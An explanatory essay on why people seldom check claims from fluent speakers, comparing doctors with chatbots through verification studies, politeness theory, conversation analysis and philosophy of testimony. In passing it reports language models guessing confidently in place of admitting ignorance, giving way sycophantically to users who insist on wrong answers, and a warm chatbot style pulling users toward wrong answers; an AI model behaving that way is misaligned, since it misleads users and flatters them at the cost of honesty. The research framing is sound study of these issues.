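# Why people do not check what a fluent conversational partner tells them

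## What does it cost to check what someone tells you?

Checking, or verification, is any step a person takes to find out whether a claim is true, by consulting another source or questioning the speaker. People often skip it, even when they doubt the claim. One explanation is that checking can look like an accusation of error or bad faith, so a listener may prefer to let a doubtful claim pass. The social cost of checking is the discomfort, offence or loss of standing that a person expects from being seen to doubt a speaker. Researchers have studied this cost mainly between people. Whether it also affects how people deal with AI chatbots is a newer question, and there is little direct evidence on it.

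Suppose a woman asks a doctor at a travel clinic whether she needs a tetanus booster. The doctor replies at once that she does, and explains how protection fades. She has a feeling that she had the injection four years ago and that it lasts for ten, but she says nothing and pays $50 for the booster.

Suppose she asks a chatbot the same question at home. It says yes and adds a paragraph on how protection fades. The reply is just as prompt and reads just as much like an expert's. She has the same doubt, but she types "thanks" and books the same $50 injection.

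Her silence with the doctor is common. In *Communicating With Physicians About Medical Decisions*, Adams, Elwyn and colleagues (2012) gave 1,340 patients a hypothetical scenario about treating heart disease. While 93.1% could imagine asking their doctor questions, only 14.0% said they would voice disagreement if the doctor's recommendation went against their preferences. These are stated intentions, and disagreeing about what one wants differs somewhat from doubting a fact. Still, the gap suggests that people find pushback (telling the speaker that a claim seems wrong, or asking them to justify it) much harder than asking for information.

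Her silence with the chatbot is more puzzling. A doctor might take offence, but *How To Do Things With Prompts* (2026) points out that chatbots have no social image whose injury would make them less cooperative. Perhaps she is polite out of habit, or perhaps she could not be bothered to speak up.

### Three ways to check

She could have asked the doctor, "Are you sure? I think I had one four years ago." She could also have searched on her phone while the doctor waited, or gone home to find her vaccination record before paying. The doctor would notice the question or the phone, but not the search at home. Because the social penalty comes from being seen to doubt, a private check largely avoids it.

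Some patients would rather check a doctor's claim privately than question it openly. One patient in *Doctor–patient communication in Southeast Asia* doubted a doctor's high blood pressure reading because the patient's own readings were never that high. The patient said nothing, "to avoid a confrontation", and planned to repeat the measurement later.

A chatbot user can easily check an answer in private. In an ordinary chat window, only what she types or uploads reaches the system, so a search in another browser tab stays private unless she pastes in what she found or has given an AI assistant access to her screen. In the experiment in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026), for example, participants could check a chatbot's answer by opening the links that came with it or by running their own internet search. *Alignment Debt* (2025) lists other everyday habits, such as consulting a second AI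 model or asking a local expert. Unlike a patient in a consulting room, a person who feels awkward about doubting a chatbot can therefore avoid the awkwardness with almost no effort. If doubting a chatbot is socially uncomfortable, the discomfort should show up mostly in what people are willing to type to it.

### Why a chatbot can be fluent and wrong

Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on large language models, which are programs that produce text piece by piece, each time choosing a likely continuation of the text so far. Developers first train a model on an enormous body of writing to learn the patterns of the language (pretraining), then train it further to make its answers more useful (post-training).

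*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) explains why pretraining yields good prose more reliably than true statements. With enough examples, a model learns to spell correctly because spelling follows regular patterns. Birthdays don't, so a model can't work out a stranger's birthday from the rest of its training text. The researchers asked DeepSeek-V3, a leading open model at the time, for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. Three attempts produced three different wrong dates, all well formed. The paper also argues mathematically that if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear there exactly once, a model fresh from pretraining should get at least 20% of the birthdays wrong, even if the text contains no mistakes.

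Post-training could teach a model to say "I don't know" in such cases, but Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests discourage this. Most of them award a point for a correct answer and nothing for a blank or an admission of ignorance, so a model that always guesses outscores an otherwise identical model that admits uncertainty. According to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), human raters also often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones, and training then rewards the confidence. A guess can therefore sound as confident as a well-founded answer, and the woman with the tetanus question cannot tell them apart by their tone.

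### When a check is worth making

A simple rule weighs what a check may save against what it costs. Check when

p × d × L > e + s

where p is the chance that the claim is wrong, d is the chance that the check would catch the error, L is the loss from acting on the wrong claim, e is the effort of checking (in time, attention or money) and s is the social cost.

Suppose the advice in the tetanus case has a 1 in 10 chance of being wrong (p = 0.1). If it is wrong, looking at her vaccination record would reveal the error 8 times in 10 (d = 0.8). The needless injection costs $50 (L), and she would pay $3 to avoid the trouble of looking (e). The expected benefit of checking is 0.1 × 0.8 × $50 = $4. If checking has no social cost, she checks, because $4 is more than $3. If checking also causes her $2 worth of embarrassment, the total cost is $5 and she does not check.

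A small embarrassment can change her decision only when the stakes are middling, as they are here. With the same p, d and e, she would skip the check for any loss below $37.50 even if nobody could take offence, and she would make it for any loss above $62.50 despite the $2 of embarrassment.

Each way of checking also has its own d, e and s. Asking the doctor might cost $1 in effort and $4 in embarrassment, a total of $5 for a $4 benefit, while finding the record at home costs $3 in effort and nothing in embarrassment. With those numbers, a patient would still check, but out of the doctor's sight, as the blood pressure patient did.

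The value of d is a particular problem when someone checks by asking a chatbot. Language models tend towards sycophancy, which *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) describes as flattering and affirming the user, potentially even when the user is objectively wrong. *Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases* (2026) reports on 38 models under social pressure, for instance from a user who insists that 5 × 9 = 54 and turns contemptuous. The oldest third of the models gave way 43% of the time, and models released since mid-2025 gave way 23%. When such a model backs down, that is only weak evidence that its original answer was wrong.

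The hardest number to estimate is p. On Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience*, a test of 6,000 questions from fields such as law, health and engineering, Claude Fable 5.1 answered 67% correctly and scored 43 on an index that subtracts wrong answers from right ones, which implies that it answered about 24% incorrectly. *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate* (Voss, 2026) reports a far lower figure for an unreleased Google model. Artificial Analysis calculates the hallucination rate only over questions that a model fails to get right. Since this model got at least 45% right, it answered no more than about 2.3% of the whole test incorrectly.

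For Full Fact's *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, fact-checkers asked leading chatbots the same everyday questions daily for ten weeks. Many answers were accurate, but some presented outdated information as current, or gave rules for one part of the United Kingdom as if they applied everywhere. Someone may know a chatbot's overall score and still not know how reliable it is on the question at hand, as *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) assumes. They therefore have to guess p, and the confident wording of the answer may well influence their guess.

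Without the s, the rule is close to one in *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026), which models a worker deciding how much effort to spend verifying an AI system's output. The gain from verifying is the chance of an AI error, times the chance of detecting it, times the value of correcting it, minus the cost of verifying. The value of correcting an error accounts for the work of redoing the task and the chance that the worker also gets it wrong. The paper shows that a tiny difference in the ability to detect errors can lead one person to verify and another to accept everything, even if both are rational. *PA-User* (2026) simulates people who accept, verify or discard what they read, depending on trust, stakes and a limited budget of effort.

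Neither model has a term for the awkwardness of checking, so the s is an addition, and the $2 is an illustration, not a measurement. The rule also leaves out the risk that a faulty check leads someone to reject a true claim. No one does this arithmetic in a consulting room, but the rule is useful because it separates several causes of the same silence.

### Other reasons for not checking

Apart from social discomfort, the most obvious reason people don't check is that checking takes effort. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) reports five studies in which 731 people solved mazes with a simulated AI. Overreliance, which means accepting an AI system's output when it is wrong, fell when the AI's explanations took less effort to check and when correct answers earned more money. The studies varied effort and reward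 but not politeness, so people can fail to check for other reasons. Outside the laboratory, checking can also be difficult for practical reasons. *Alignment Debt* mentions unreliable internet connections, paywalled journals and the price of mobile data.

Trust may also be justified, in which case p really is low. Sperber, Clément and colleagues (2010) observe in *Epistemic Vigilance* that other people are generally mistaken no more often than we are, and that they know things we do not. They say that whether vigilance about others' competence is worthwhile depends on its "cost and reliability", which correspond roughly to e and d. A patient who accepts a good doctor's answer without checking may not be making a mistake.

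Two further explanations concern people who never properly weigh whether to check. Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated aid instead of looking for and weighing other information. Processing fluency is how easy a statement is to take in, which people can mistake for a sign of truth. Fluent wording can lower the listener's estimate of p without changing the real p.

Failing to check is not by itself evidence of a social cost, because other reasons lead to the same behavior. In the worked example, the woman skips the check if embarrassment costs her $2, but also if there is no embarrassment and the effort costs $5, or if she has good grounds to put the chance of error at 3%.

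Asking people for their reasons helps only somewhat, because they tend to have several. Levy, Scherer and colleagues (2018), in *Prevalence of and Factors Associated With Patient Nondisclosure of Medically Relevant Information*, surveyed two samples of American adults, and 45.7% of the younger sample had at some time hidden a disagreement with a clinician's recommendation. When people in this sample withheld information of any kind, they said they feared seeming a difficult patient in 50.8% of cases, did not want to take up more of the clinician's time in 45.2%, and thought it did not matter in 38.6%. Only the fear of seeming difficult is clearly social. Surgical patients in *The patient and clinician experience of informed consent for surgery* likewise mentioned trust in the doctor, their own lack of knowledge and the wish to remain a "good" patient. One participant in *Not All Uncertainty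 Is Equal* skipped the check because the AI tool seemed to have summarised all the key information, which is a judgement about the answer, not a matter of courtesy.

A better test would vary who can see the check while keeping the effort, the stakes and the speaker's reliability the same. If people check more when the speaker cannot notice, a social cost is the likely reason. The blood pressure patient, who chose extra effort later over asking a question on the spot, is close to a natural example.

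Five more terms are common in research on the subject:

- Face: the public self-image that people in a conversation try to protect, their own and each other's.
- Insinuation anxiety: the worry that an adviser will read the rejection of their advice as a sign of distrust.
- Epistemic deference: believing something because a better-informed source says it, in place of one's own judgement.
- Computers as social actors: the theory, which *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) credits to Nass and colleagues in 1994, that people apply social rules to computers without thinking about it.
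- Source monitoring: the mental process of working out where a memory or belief came from.

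## How often do people check a chatbot's answers?

How often people check a chatbot's answers varies. In an experiment that logged which web pages people opened, about two in five participants consulted ordinary websites for every question, and almost a third never did. People seem to check less often in everyday use, though every method of counting checks misses some.

### An experiment that logged the checks

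In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) recruited people online to answer six multiple-choice factual questions. Each question appeared with an answer from a chatbot built on OpenAI's GPT-4.1. For each person, the chatbot was right on three questions and wrong on three. One question was which single man-eating animal has caused the most deaths. The right answer was the Champawat tigress, and the chatbot's wrong answer was the *Anopheles* mosquito.

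Participants could write to the chatbot, press a "Web Search" button that opened Google's results for the question, or use any other source they liked. A browser extension recorded the address of every page they opened, so the researchers did not rely on participants' memories. After discarding careless responses, the researchers had data on 199 people.

Of these 199 participants, 82 consulted non-AI pages on all six questions, 63 on none, and only 54 on some. Non-AI pages exclude other chatbots and AI-generated search summaries. Even counting those as checks, 28% of participants never opened an outside page.

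Fewer people questioned the chatbot itself. About 60% never wrote to it, and on any given question more than three quarters sent no message. People may have felt awkward typing a doubt, or they may have thought a second source was better evidence than asking the same chatbot twice. The researchers counted messages without separating objections from follow-up questions, so their figures don't show which explanation is right.

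The rates of outside checking are probably higher than in ordinary life. The study put a search button beside every answer, which few chatbots do, and participants knew that the researchers could see which pages they opened. Most people who began the survey dropped out when they learned about the extension, and those who stayed may not be typical. On the other hand, some may have avoided the tracking by looking things up in a separate window, and participants had little incentive to check, since only 10p a question was at stake on top of an hourly payment.

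### The person or the question?

On any one question, about 55% of participants opened a non-AI page. If everyone had a 55% chance of checking each answer, independently of their other choices, about 6 of the 199 would have checked all six answers and about 2 would have checked none. In fact, 82 checked all six and 63 checked none, so most people evidently had a policy of checking either every answer or none.

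Which question people were answering made almost no difference to whether they checked. The share who opened a non-AI page ranged only from 54% to 56% across the six questions, and it would have varied more if some had seemed much more doubtful than others. Yazan and colleagues also fitted a statistical model that estimates a baseline tendency to check for each person and each question. The baselines varied widely between people (a variance of 28.5) but not at all between questions (a variance of 0.00).

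People also checked right answers about as often as wrong ones. The two kinds were similar in structure and style, so participants had to rely mostly on their own knowledge to tell them apart, and most rated themselves unfamiliar with the topics.

However, all six questions were about obscure facts and worth the same few pence, so the loss from a wrong answer (the L in the rule for when a check is worthwhile) never changed. Someone who doesn't check a doubtful claim about mosquitoes might still look up a drug dose. The experiment shows that people differ greatly in how much they check when the stakes are constant and low, but it can't show how much the same person's checking would change if the stakes rose.

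Nor does it show why some people never looked anything up. Some may simply have cared little about a paid survey.

### What trust predicted

The table gives the main results on who looked further. Each number is a coefficient from a logistic model, a standard method for yes-or-no outcomes. A positive coefficient means that the factor on the left was associated with a greater chance of the action at the top, and a negative coefficient means a smaller chance. The p-value is the probability of getting a coefficient at least that far from zero if there were no real link. Researchers usually call a result significant when p is below .05.

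| | Wrote to the chatbot | Opened another AI source | Opened a non-AI page |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in chatbots | 0.99 (p = .032) | −1.18 (p = .003) | −2.72 (p < .001) |
| Thought the question hard for the chatbot | 0.23 (p = .100) | 0.20 (p = .159) | 0.41 (p = .007) |
| Chatbot's answer was right | −0.20 (p = .408) | −0.13 (p = .592) | 0.02 (p = .922) |
| Chatbot had a warm style | −0.72 (p = .388) | 0.24 (p = .751) | −0.59 (p = .502) |

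Trust was the strongest predictor. The researchers measured it by asking participants to rate four statements, such as "I can trust AI chatbots", from 1 to 7. The odds of opening a non-AI page were about 15 times lower for someone about one point more trusting than an otherwise similar person. More trusting people were more likely to write to the chatbot, which Yazan and colleagues interpret as using the chatbot to verify its own answers.

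Participants rated their trust after the task, so the direction of cause is uncertain. Distrustful people may have checked more, or people who checked may have found mistakes and become less trusting, and either would produce the same coefficient.

People familiar with AI terms such as "hallucination" and "token" were no more likely than others to check the chatbot's answers elsewhere, but they picked the right answer more often when the chatbot was wrong.

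People who opened more non-AI web pages were not more accurate either, but those who tended to consult other AI sources were somewhat more accurate. One likely reason the web pages did not help is that, for each question, the researchers had the chatbot give the most common misleading answer they found in search results, so a quick search could easily turn up the same mistake. This made d in the rule for when to check (the chance that a check catches an error) unusually low, so someone could check every answer and still believe a wrong one, such as the mosquito answer.

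### Did a warm manner discourage checking?

The researchers also tested the effect of manners more directly by randomly giving some participants a neutral chatbot and others a warm one. Both gave the same answers, but the warm one began with "Amazing question!", used emojis and emotional words, and ended by offering to explore the topic further. If a chatbot's friendliness makes doubting it feel rude, people with the warm one should have checked other sources less.

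The chatbot's warm style had no significant effect on whether people opened another AI source or a non-AI page, or on whether they wrote to the chatbot. The estimates are imprecise, though, and the study could have missed a real effect in either direction. For non-AI pages, the data are compatible with the warm style cutting the odds of checking to a tenth, tripling them, or anything in between. The chatbots also differed modestly in warmth, with participants rating the neutral one 4.78 out of 7 and the warm one 5.66.

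The warm style roughly doubled the odds that a person would choose the chatbot's wrong option (coefficient 0.72, p = .030). Yazan and colleagues suggest that warmth influences people without their noticing, by making them favour the chatbot when their sources conflict. Only seven participants mentioned the chatbot's manner when explaining how they had decided whom to believe, and four of them counted it against the chatbot.

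This evidence is suggestive at best. Agreement with right answers rose by nearly as much (0.66, p = .057), and the effect across all answers was not significant (0.47, p = .077). Perhaps the warm style makes people agree with a chatbot more, whether or not it is right. The warm style did not significantly reduce accuracy on the questions where the chatbot was wrong, presumably because someone who rejected its answer still had to choose among three other options, two of them wrong.

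It is also unclear whether courtesy explains any of this. Participants disagreed by ticking a different box and never had to tell the chatbot they thought it was wrong. A friendly tone may have made disagreement feel unkind, or it may have made the answer seem more reliable. The experiment did not measure social discomfort, so it could not separate these explanations, and it had no human adviser for comparison.

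### Logs of ordinary use

Outside experiments, a growing number of people have AI answers they could check. Abu-Fadel (2026), in *AI information gateway use grows, but audiences still reject AI-made news*, reports that 38% of people in a nine-country survey had used generative AI to get information in the past week, up from 24% in 2025.

The best-known behavioural figures are for AI summaries in search results, which are similar to chatbot answers. Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links*, published in July 2025, uses browsing records of 900 American adults from that March. About 12,600 of their roughly 69,000 Google searches produced an AI summary. People clicked a link in the summary in 1% of visits to these pages and an ordinary search result in 8%, compared with 15% for ordinary results on pages without a summary. They stopped browsing after 26% of visits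 to pages with a summary and 16% of visits to pages without one.

Google called the methodology flawed and the sample of searches unrepresentative, according to PPC Land, a marketing news site. The 1% figure also calls for caution because Google tends to show summaries for searches phrased as questions, many of which have short answers that need no further reading. And Pew Research Center counted visits, not people, so the figure does not mean that one person in a hundred checks.

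Clicking a cited source is only one way to check a chatbot's answer, and apparently not a popular one. In the experiment by Yazan and colleagues, only about 1% of the non-AI pages that participants opened were pages the chatbot had linked to. Even determined checkers preferred to search for themselves. In the Pew records, around two thirds of Google searches ended with the person searching again or going to a site that was not among the results, regardless of what the results page looked like. Some of those people may have been checking, but the records don't show their reasons.

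The *AI Fluency Index* (Anthropic, 2026) looked for 11 habits of skilled use in 9,830 longer conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot. The conversations came from one week in January 2026, and an automated classifier identified the habits. Three of the habits involve scrutiny of what Claude wrote: checking facts, pointing out missing context and asking Claude to explain its reasoning. Unlike clicks, these checks take place in the chat itself, where any awkwardness about doubting Claude ought to show.

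Users checked Claude's answers less when it produced a finished piece of work such as a document, an app or a piece of code. The share of conversations in which users checked facts was 3.7 percentage points lower than in other conversations, the share in which they questioned the reasoning was 3.1 points lower, and the share in which they pointed out missing context was 5.2 points lower. But they gave Claude more detailed instructions, so they were not simply less engaged.

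Anthropic suggests that polished work looks as if it needs no scrutiny, that accuracy matters less in some of these tasks, and that people may test the work outside the chat. A programmer, for example, can check code thoroughly by running it, without expressing any doubt to Claude. Politeness does not obviously explain the difference, since any social standing Claude has is the same whether it writes a paragraph or an app.

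The index also found that users who built on earlier replies were 5.6 times as likely to question Claude's reasoning as those who took the first answer and moved on. Questioning an answer is itself a way of continuing the conversation, so this does not show that longer conversations make people more critical.

### What people say they do

Surveys give much higher figures than the click records. For its *Generative AI and news report 2025*, the Reuters Institute for the Study of Journalism at the University of Oxford surveyed about 2,000 people in each of six countries in the summer of 2025. Among those who had seen AI answers in search results in the past week, 33% said they always or often clicked through to the links, 37% said they sometimes did, and 28% said they rarely or never did.

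The Reuters Institute considers these figures broadly in line with web-tracking data, but they are hard to reconcile with Pew's 1%. If everyone saw the same number of summaries, the 33% clicked on only half of theirs, and nobody else ever clicked, the overall rate would still be about 16%. Differences between the countries and between the questions may explain some of the gap, as may heavy users, who could account for many of the visits and few of the clicks. But the most likely explanation is that people overestimate how often they click, or give the answer they wish were true.

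For standalone chatbots, the figures come from people who use them to get news. In the Reuters Institute's 2026 survey, 42% of these users said they always or often clicked through to the original sources, ranging from 26% in Denmark to 56% in South Korea, according to the trade magazine Press Gazette. The Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026) gives a figure of 4%, but as a share of all respondents, most of whom do not use chatbots for news. *Unreliable AI answers are ‘good enough’ for most users of platforms* (Reeves, 2026) reports a lower figure than 42% from a British Ipsos survey, in which one in four ChatGPT users said they clicked through to links. That survey was part of a study for a trade body of online publishers, who lose readers when people do not click.

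People who click through to a source are not always checking the answer, either. Among chatbot users who said they clicked through to news sources, 51% told the Reuters Institute that they wanted more detail. According to The Decoder, an AI news site, 44% wanted to verify the facts and 43% wanted to find out about the source, so people could evidently give more than one reason. The last two reasons were more common among chatbot users than among people who clicked through from search engines or social media, which suggests that some doubt about chatbots does lead people to act.

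The difference between clicking and checking may also explain why the survey and the experiment seem to disagree about trust. In the 2025 survey, 46% of people who trusted AI search answers said they always or often clicked the links, compared with 20% of those who distrusted them. But in the experiment, trusting people were much less likely to look elsewhere. The Reuters Institute suggests that people may click to read more about an answer they already believe, or come to trust the answers because the sources support them. People who distrust a search summary may also skip it and go straight to the ordinary results. Participants in the experiment could not skip the chatbot's answer, because they had to report it.

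People do not always exaggerate their checking. When Yazan and colleagues asked participants to write down how they had decided whether to trust the chatbot, only 33 said they always checked, although 82 had opened non-AI pages on every question. Another 115 described checking under certain conditions, and 51 did not mention checking. The question was about trust, not frequency, which may have given people less reason to boast. Also, someone who wrote "I check when it sounds wrong" may have checked all six answers because they all sounded wrong.

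### The reasons people give

In those written answers, people usually said they checked because the chatbot's answer felt wrong, and settled on an answer because several sources agreed. Nineteen people said they trusted chatbots by default, and 31 said they distrusted them. One who trusted them wrote, "I use chatgpt through my day, so I kind of blindly trust it".

In comments that the Reuters Institute collected in 2025, people who trusted AI search answers praised their speed and convenience, and many thought that AI knows more because it draws on so much material. One wrote that the answer is "usually close to what I'm looking for", which suggests that an approximate answer was enough. Others said that they treated the AI answer as a first pass and then looked at other sources, especially on health or politics. If they do as they say, the stakes affect checking more in everyday life than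 they could in a quiz.

These reasons fit explanations based on effort, trust and low stakes. Neither group of researchers describes politeness as a theme, and none of the comments they quote mentions a wish not to offend the AI. But this is weak evidence that manners play no part, because both groups asked people why they trusted or doubted an answer, which invites them to talk about the answer rather than how it would feel to question it. People may also be reluctant to admit being polite to a computer program, or may not have noticed that they were. Neither group asked directly whether people feared seeming difficult, a reason that patients often gave Levy and colleagues.

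## Why is it awkward to doubt someone to their face?

Patients who keep a disagreement to themselves often say they were afraid of seeming difficult. Sociologists and linguists explain that fear with the idea of face, or public self-image. People who speak as if they know something present themselves as knowing it, and openly doubting them challenges that image.

### Face

In *Interaction Ritual*, the sociologist Erving Goffman (1967) defines face as "the positive social value a person effectively claims for himself" by the way he acts in an encounter. The doctor at the travel clinic claims to be knowledgeable about vaccines. If the patient shows that the answer was wrong, the doctor loses face and will probably feel embarrassed. The patient probably will too, because people usually care about each other's face as well as their own.

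According to Goffman, people expect one another to show self-respect and consideration for others' feelings, so they tend to let one another's claims stand for the time being. He calls this a "working" acceptance, because people pay lip service to judgements they do not share. A considerate person also leaves out facts that would contradict someone else's claims. The patient's memory of an injection four years ago is such a fact, so her silence need not mean that she believes the doctor.

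Goffman notes that street salesmen can exploit this considerateness. A salesman puts on a show that will embarrass him if the customer doesn't buy, so the customer buys to spare him. The doctor isn't trying to exploit the patient, but the patient may be paying her $50 for much the same reason.

A doubter also risks her own face. She may have the date wrong, and if the doctor simply replies "Yes, quite sure", she must either back down, which makes her question look like a bluff, or press on and risk a scene. Goffman describes this dilemma for people who challenge someone's misconduct, and it seems to apply equally to people who challenge a fact.

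His evidence is mostly observation and anecdote. It makes it plausible that people find checking socially awkward, but it cannot show how awkward they find it or how often the awkwardness stops them.

### How much does "Are you sure?" weigh?

Penelope Brown and Stephen Levinson turned Goffman's idea into a theory of polite language in their book *Politeness* (1987). They divide face into positive face, the wish for other people's approval, and negative face, the wish to act without interference. A face-threatening act goes against either wish. Asking "Are you sure?" mainly threatens positive face, since it suggests that the other person may be wrong.

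Brown and Levinson say that people judge the weight of such an act by adding up three things:

W = D + P + R

W is the weight of the act, D is the social distance between the two people, P is the hearer's power over the speaker, and R is how serious their culture considers the act. These scales have no natural units, so the scores in the table, from 1 to 5, are invented to show how the sum works. The consultant is a senior hospital specialist.

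| "Are you sure?" said to | D | P | R | W |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A friend, about when a film starts | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| A stranger, about the way to the station | 4 | 1 | 2 | 7 |
| A consultant, about a diagnosis | 4 | 5 | 4 | 13 |

The words are the same each time, but R is higher for the consultant because consultants are supposed to be good at diagnosis, while nobody's standing depends on knowing when a film starts.

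The more offence a correction could cause, the more carefully people phrase it. Someone might tell a friend flatly, "No, it's half past," but ask a stranger, "Sorry, isn't it the other way?" A patient might apologise before questioning a consultant ("I've probably misunderstood, but...") or drop a hint they can deny meant disagreement, such as "My last scan was clear." The final option Brown and Levinson list is to say nothing.

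The theory also suggests why patients in the heart disease survey were much more willing to ask their doctor questions than to voice disagreement. D and P were the same in both cases because the doctor was the same. Within the theory, the difference must therefore come from R, with disagreeing with a doctor ranked as a more serious act than asking for information.

The other person's power seems to affect how awkward it is to doubt them. Goffman repeats the cynical advice of an eminent British civil servant, who said that nobody need consider a junior clerk's feelings when removing him from a post, but that a Permanent Secretary's feelings matter a great deal. It is less clear that strangers are more awkward to doubt than people we know. Goffman points out that people can afford to be humiliated in front of someone they will never meet again, which could make a stranger easier to question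 than a colleague. A friend's disbelief may also hurt more than a stranger's, because a friend has more reason to trust you.

### Is the theory too Western?

Brown and Levinson thought the basic logic of politeness was universal, and drew mainly on English, Tamil and Tzeltal, a Mayan language spoken in Mexico. The main criticism is that they wrongly assumed people everywhere fit a Western idea of the person as an individual guarding a private territory.

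In 1988, the linguist Yoshiko Matsumoto used Japanese to challenge Brown and Levinson's theory of politeness. One customary Japanese greeting at a first meeting is in effect a request to treat the speaker well. Under the theory, this request imposes on a stranger and should need softening. In Japan it is a courtesy, because it acknowledges that the speaker depends on the other person.

*Toward a Performative Understanding of Politeness* (Rudick and McGeough, 2019) reviews challenges to the theory's use of Goffman's concept of face and to its assumptions about speakers' intentions. Letting D, P and R vary between cultures, as the formula does, cannot fully answer the critics, because they doubt that the theory correctly describes what people are protecting.

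The criticism may matter less for checking than for requests. *Can LLMs Ground when they (Don't) Know* (Lachenmaier, Sieker and Zarrieß, 2025) cites studies in which speakers from various cultures avoided explicit contradiction, and another in which people took similar care even with robots. The reluctance to contradict is therefore not limited to the English. Its strength could still vary greatly, so an estimate of how awkward it is to question a doctor in London may be wrong for Jakarta.

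### Disagreement comes late

Conversation analysts test ideas like these against recordings of ordinary talk, which they transcribe in enough detail to show split-second pauses. In 1984 Anita Pomerantz described how people usually agree with each other's opinions at once and in plain words. When they disagree, they usually delay, and often begin with something that sounds like agreement.

Suppose Priya and Tom are leaving a party and Priya says, "The last train's at ten to twelve." If Tom agrees, he says "Yes, ten to" almost before she has finished. If he thinks she is wrong, he pauses briefly, then says, "Well, it normally is. I just wonder if it's a bit earlier on Sundays."

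*Preference Organization* (Pillet-Shore, 2017) surveys more than 45 years of research and describes the same contrast for invitations, offers and requests. In one recording, Ann accepts an invitation while her friend Bella is still speaking. In another, Bella invites Ann over for coffee that morning. Ann breathes in, laughs, calls the offer "awfully sweet", says she doesn't think she can make it, and explains that she has an advertisement in the newspaper and must stay near the phone.

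The delay gives the first speaker a chance to revise the claim. Priya may notice Tom's silence and add, "Or is that Saturdays?" Tom then has no need to disagree, and a reader of the transcript would hardly know that he had doubted her. Some doubts must go unnoticed in this way, even though they led the speaker to reconsider.

### Leaving room for self-correction

People also leave each other room to correct their own mistakes, as Schegloff, Jefferson and Sacks showed in *The Preference for Self-Correction in the Organization of Repair in Conversation* (1977). Speakers correct themselves far more often than listeners correct them, and they usually do so before anyone else has had a turn to speak.

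A listener who notices a mistake rarely interrupts. She lets the speaker finish, often waits a moment longer, and then draws attention to the mistake without correcting it. Suppose Tom says, "Take the second left after the church", and Priya knows it is the third. She only asks, "The second?", and Tom corrects himself by saying, "Third, sorry."

In a recording that Schegloff and colleagues quote, one person says it is about three o'clock and plans a phone call accordingly. The other asks, "What time is it?" The first speaker answers, "Three, isn't it?" The questioner then admits to having thought it was earlier, and the first speaker says, "Oh, two. Sorry." The questioner doubted the time from the start but asked as if simply wanting to know it.

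Hints like these can fail. In another recording, three children play tag in a pool. The boy who is "it" counts to six and then says "eleven, eight, nine, ten". One girl repeats the "eleven" as a question, and he says it again. He changes it to seven only after a second girl asks "Eleven?" A doctor who hears "The booster?" may likewise answer "Yes, the booster", mistaking the doubt for trouble hearing.

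When listeners do offer a correction, they tend to soften it. One man in the recordings, told to listen to the pigeons, says, "Quail, I think." He was wrong, so the "I think" also spared him some embarrassment.

Schegloff and colleagues explain why even a helpful correction can sound like an attack. A listener who understands a remark well enough to correct it could also carry on with the conversation, and listeners nearly always do. When a listener corrects the remark instead, the speaker often hears disagreement. Speakers can also hear a question as a sign that disagreement is coming. Few people, for example, would take "Are you sure?" as a question about how confident they are.

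Adults correct children fairly freely, which the researchers noted as an apparent exception. People may do the same with anyone who is still learning. If so, a patient who flatly corrects a consultant is speaking to the consultant as if to a beginner, which would help explain why it feels so rude.

These recordings show what people do, but not why they do it. Schegloff and colleagues use "preference" to mean a pattern in the order and design of turns, and say explicitly that they do not mean a motive. Pillet-Shore connects the patterns with saving face, but she too describes public conduct, not private feelings. Tom may hesitate because he dreads offending Priya, or just because that is how people disagree in English. Also, many of the mistakes studied in the 1977 paper are slips of the tongue, which are less embarrassing than errors of professional judgement.

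### Why disbelief can insult

Philosophers have also studied this awkwardness, by asking what people do when they tell each other things. Hazlett (2017) starts from two remarks. J. L. Austin wrote in 1946 that if I have said I know something, "you insult me in a special way by refusing to accept it." In 1979 Elizabeth Anscombe wrote that it is an insult not to be believed. Both remarks are about how the listener treats the speaker, not about whether what the speaker said is true.

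Richard Moran's *Getting Told and Being Believed* separates believing a statement from believing the speaker. A woman who reads in her vaccination record that she needs a booster believes the statement, while one who accepts it because her doctor told her so believes the doctor. On Moran's account, someone who tells you something takes responsibility for its truth, which gives you a reason to believe it. Moran calls what the speaker provides a "guarantee", a word Goldberg quotes in discussing the idea.

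The distinction explains how checking what someone says can offend them even when it proves them right. Suppose the patient looks up her record, finds that her last injection was eleven years ago and says, "You're right, I do need one." She now agrees with the doctor because of the record, and the doctor may feel that a professional opinion should have been enough.

Hinchman (2005), in *Telling as Inviting to Trust*, describes telling as an invitation to trust the speaker. Suppose a woman tells a man who evidently needs to know the time that it is noon. If he treats her words as no reason at all to think it is noon, he has turned down her invitation, and she can fairly feel slighted. If he had only overheard her telling someone else, ignoring it would not necessarily have slighted her, because she had not invited him to trust her.

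Hinchman uses "slight" to mean a failure to recognise someone, which need not be an insult. He adds that the woman has no grounds to feel slighted if the man has just seen her bang her watch against a lamp-post, because he still trusts her and doubts only the watch. She also has no complaint if she got the time from a third person whom he has reason to distrust.

Those exceptions cover many everyday checks. The patient at the travel clinic remembers an injection the doctor may not know about. If she says, "I think I had one four years ago, and it might not be on your system", her doubt is about the records, much as the man's is about the watch. If she asks only "Are you sure?", the doctor has to guess what she thinks is wrong.

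### What does a listener owe?

*Testimonial Insult* examines an argument that we sometimes have a moral reason to believe what people say. Disbelieving people because we doubt their credibility seems to insult them, and there are moral reasons not to insult people.

The conclusion is hard to accept. A patient who believed her doctor purely out of kindness would not be giving the doctor much of a compliment, since her belief would have nothing to do with the doctor's knowledge. She also might not be able to believe for that reason, because people can decide to keep quiet or nod but can't easily decide to think that an injection is necessary.

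In *Conversational Pressure* (2020), Sanford Goldberg argues that someone who tells you something can expect you to assess it properly and give their word the credit it deserves, but you don't owe them belief. A man wrongs a well-qualified doctor if he dismisses what she says because she is a woman, but not if he gives her expertise its due weight and still has doubts.

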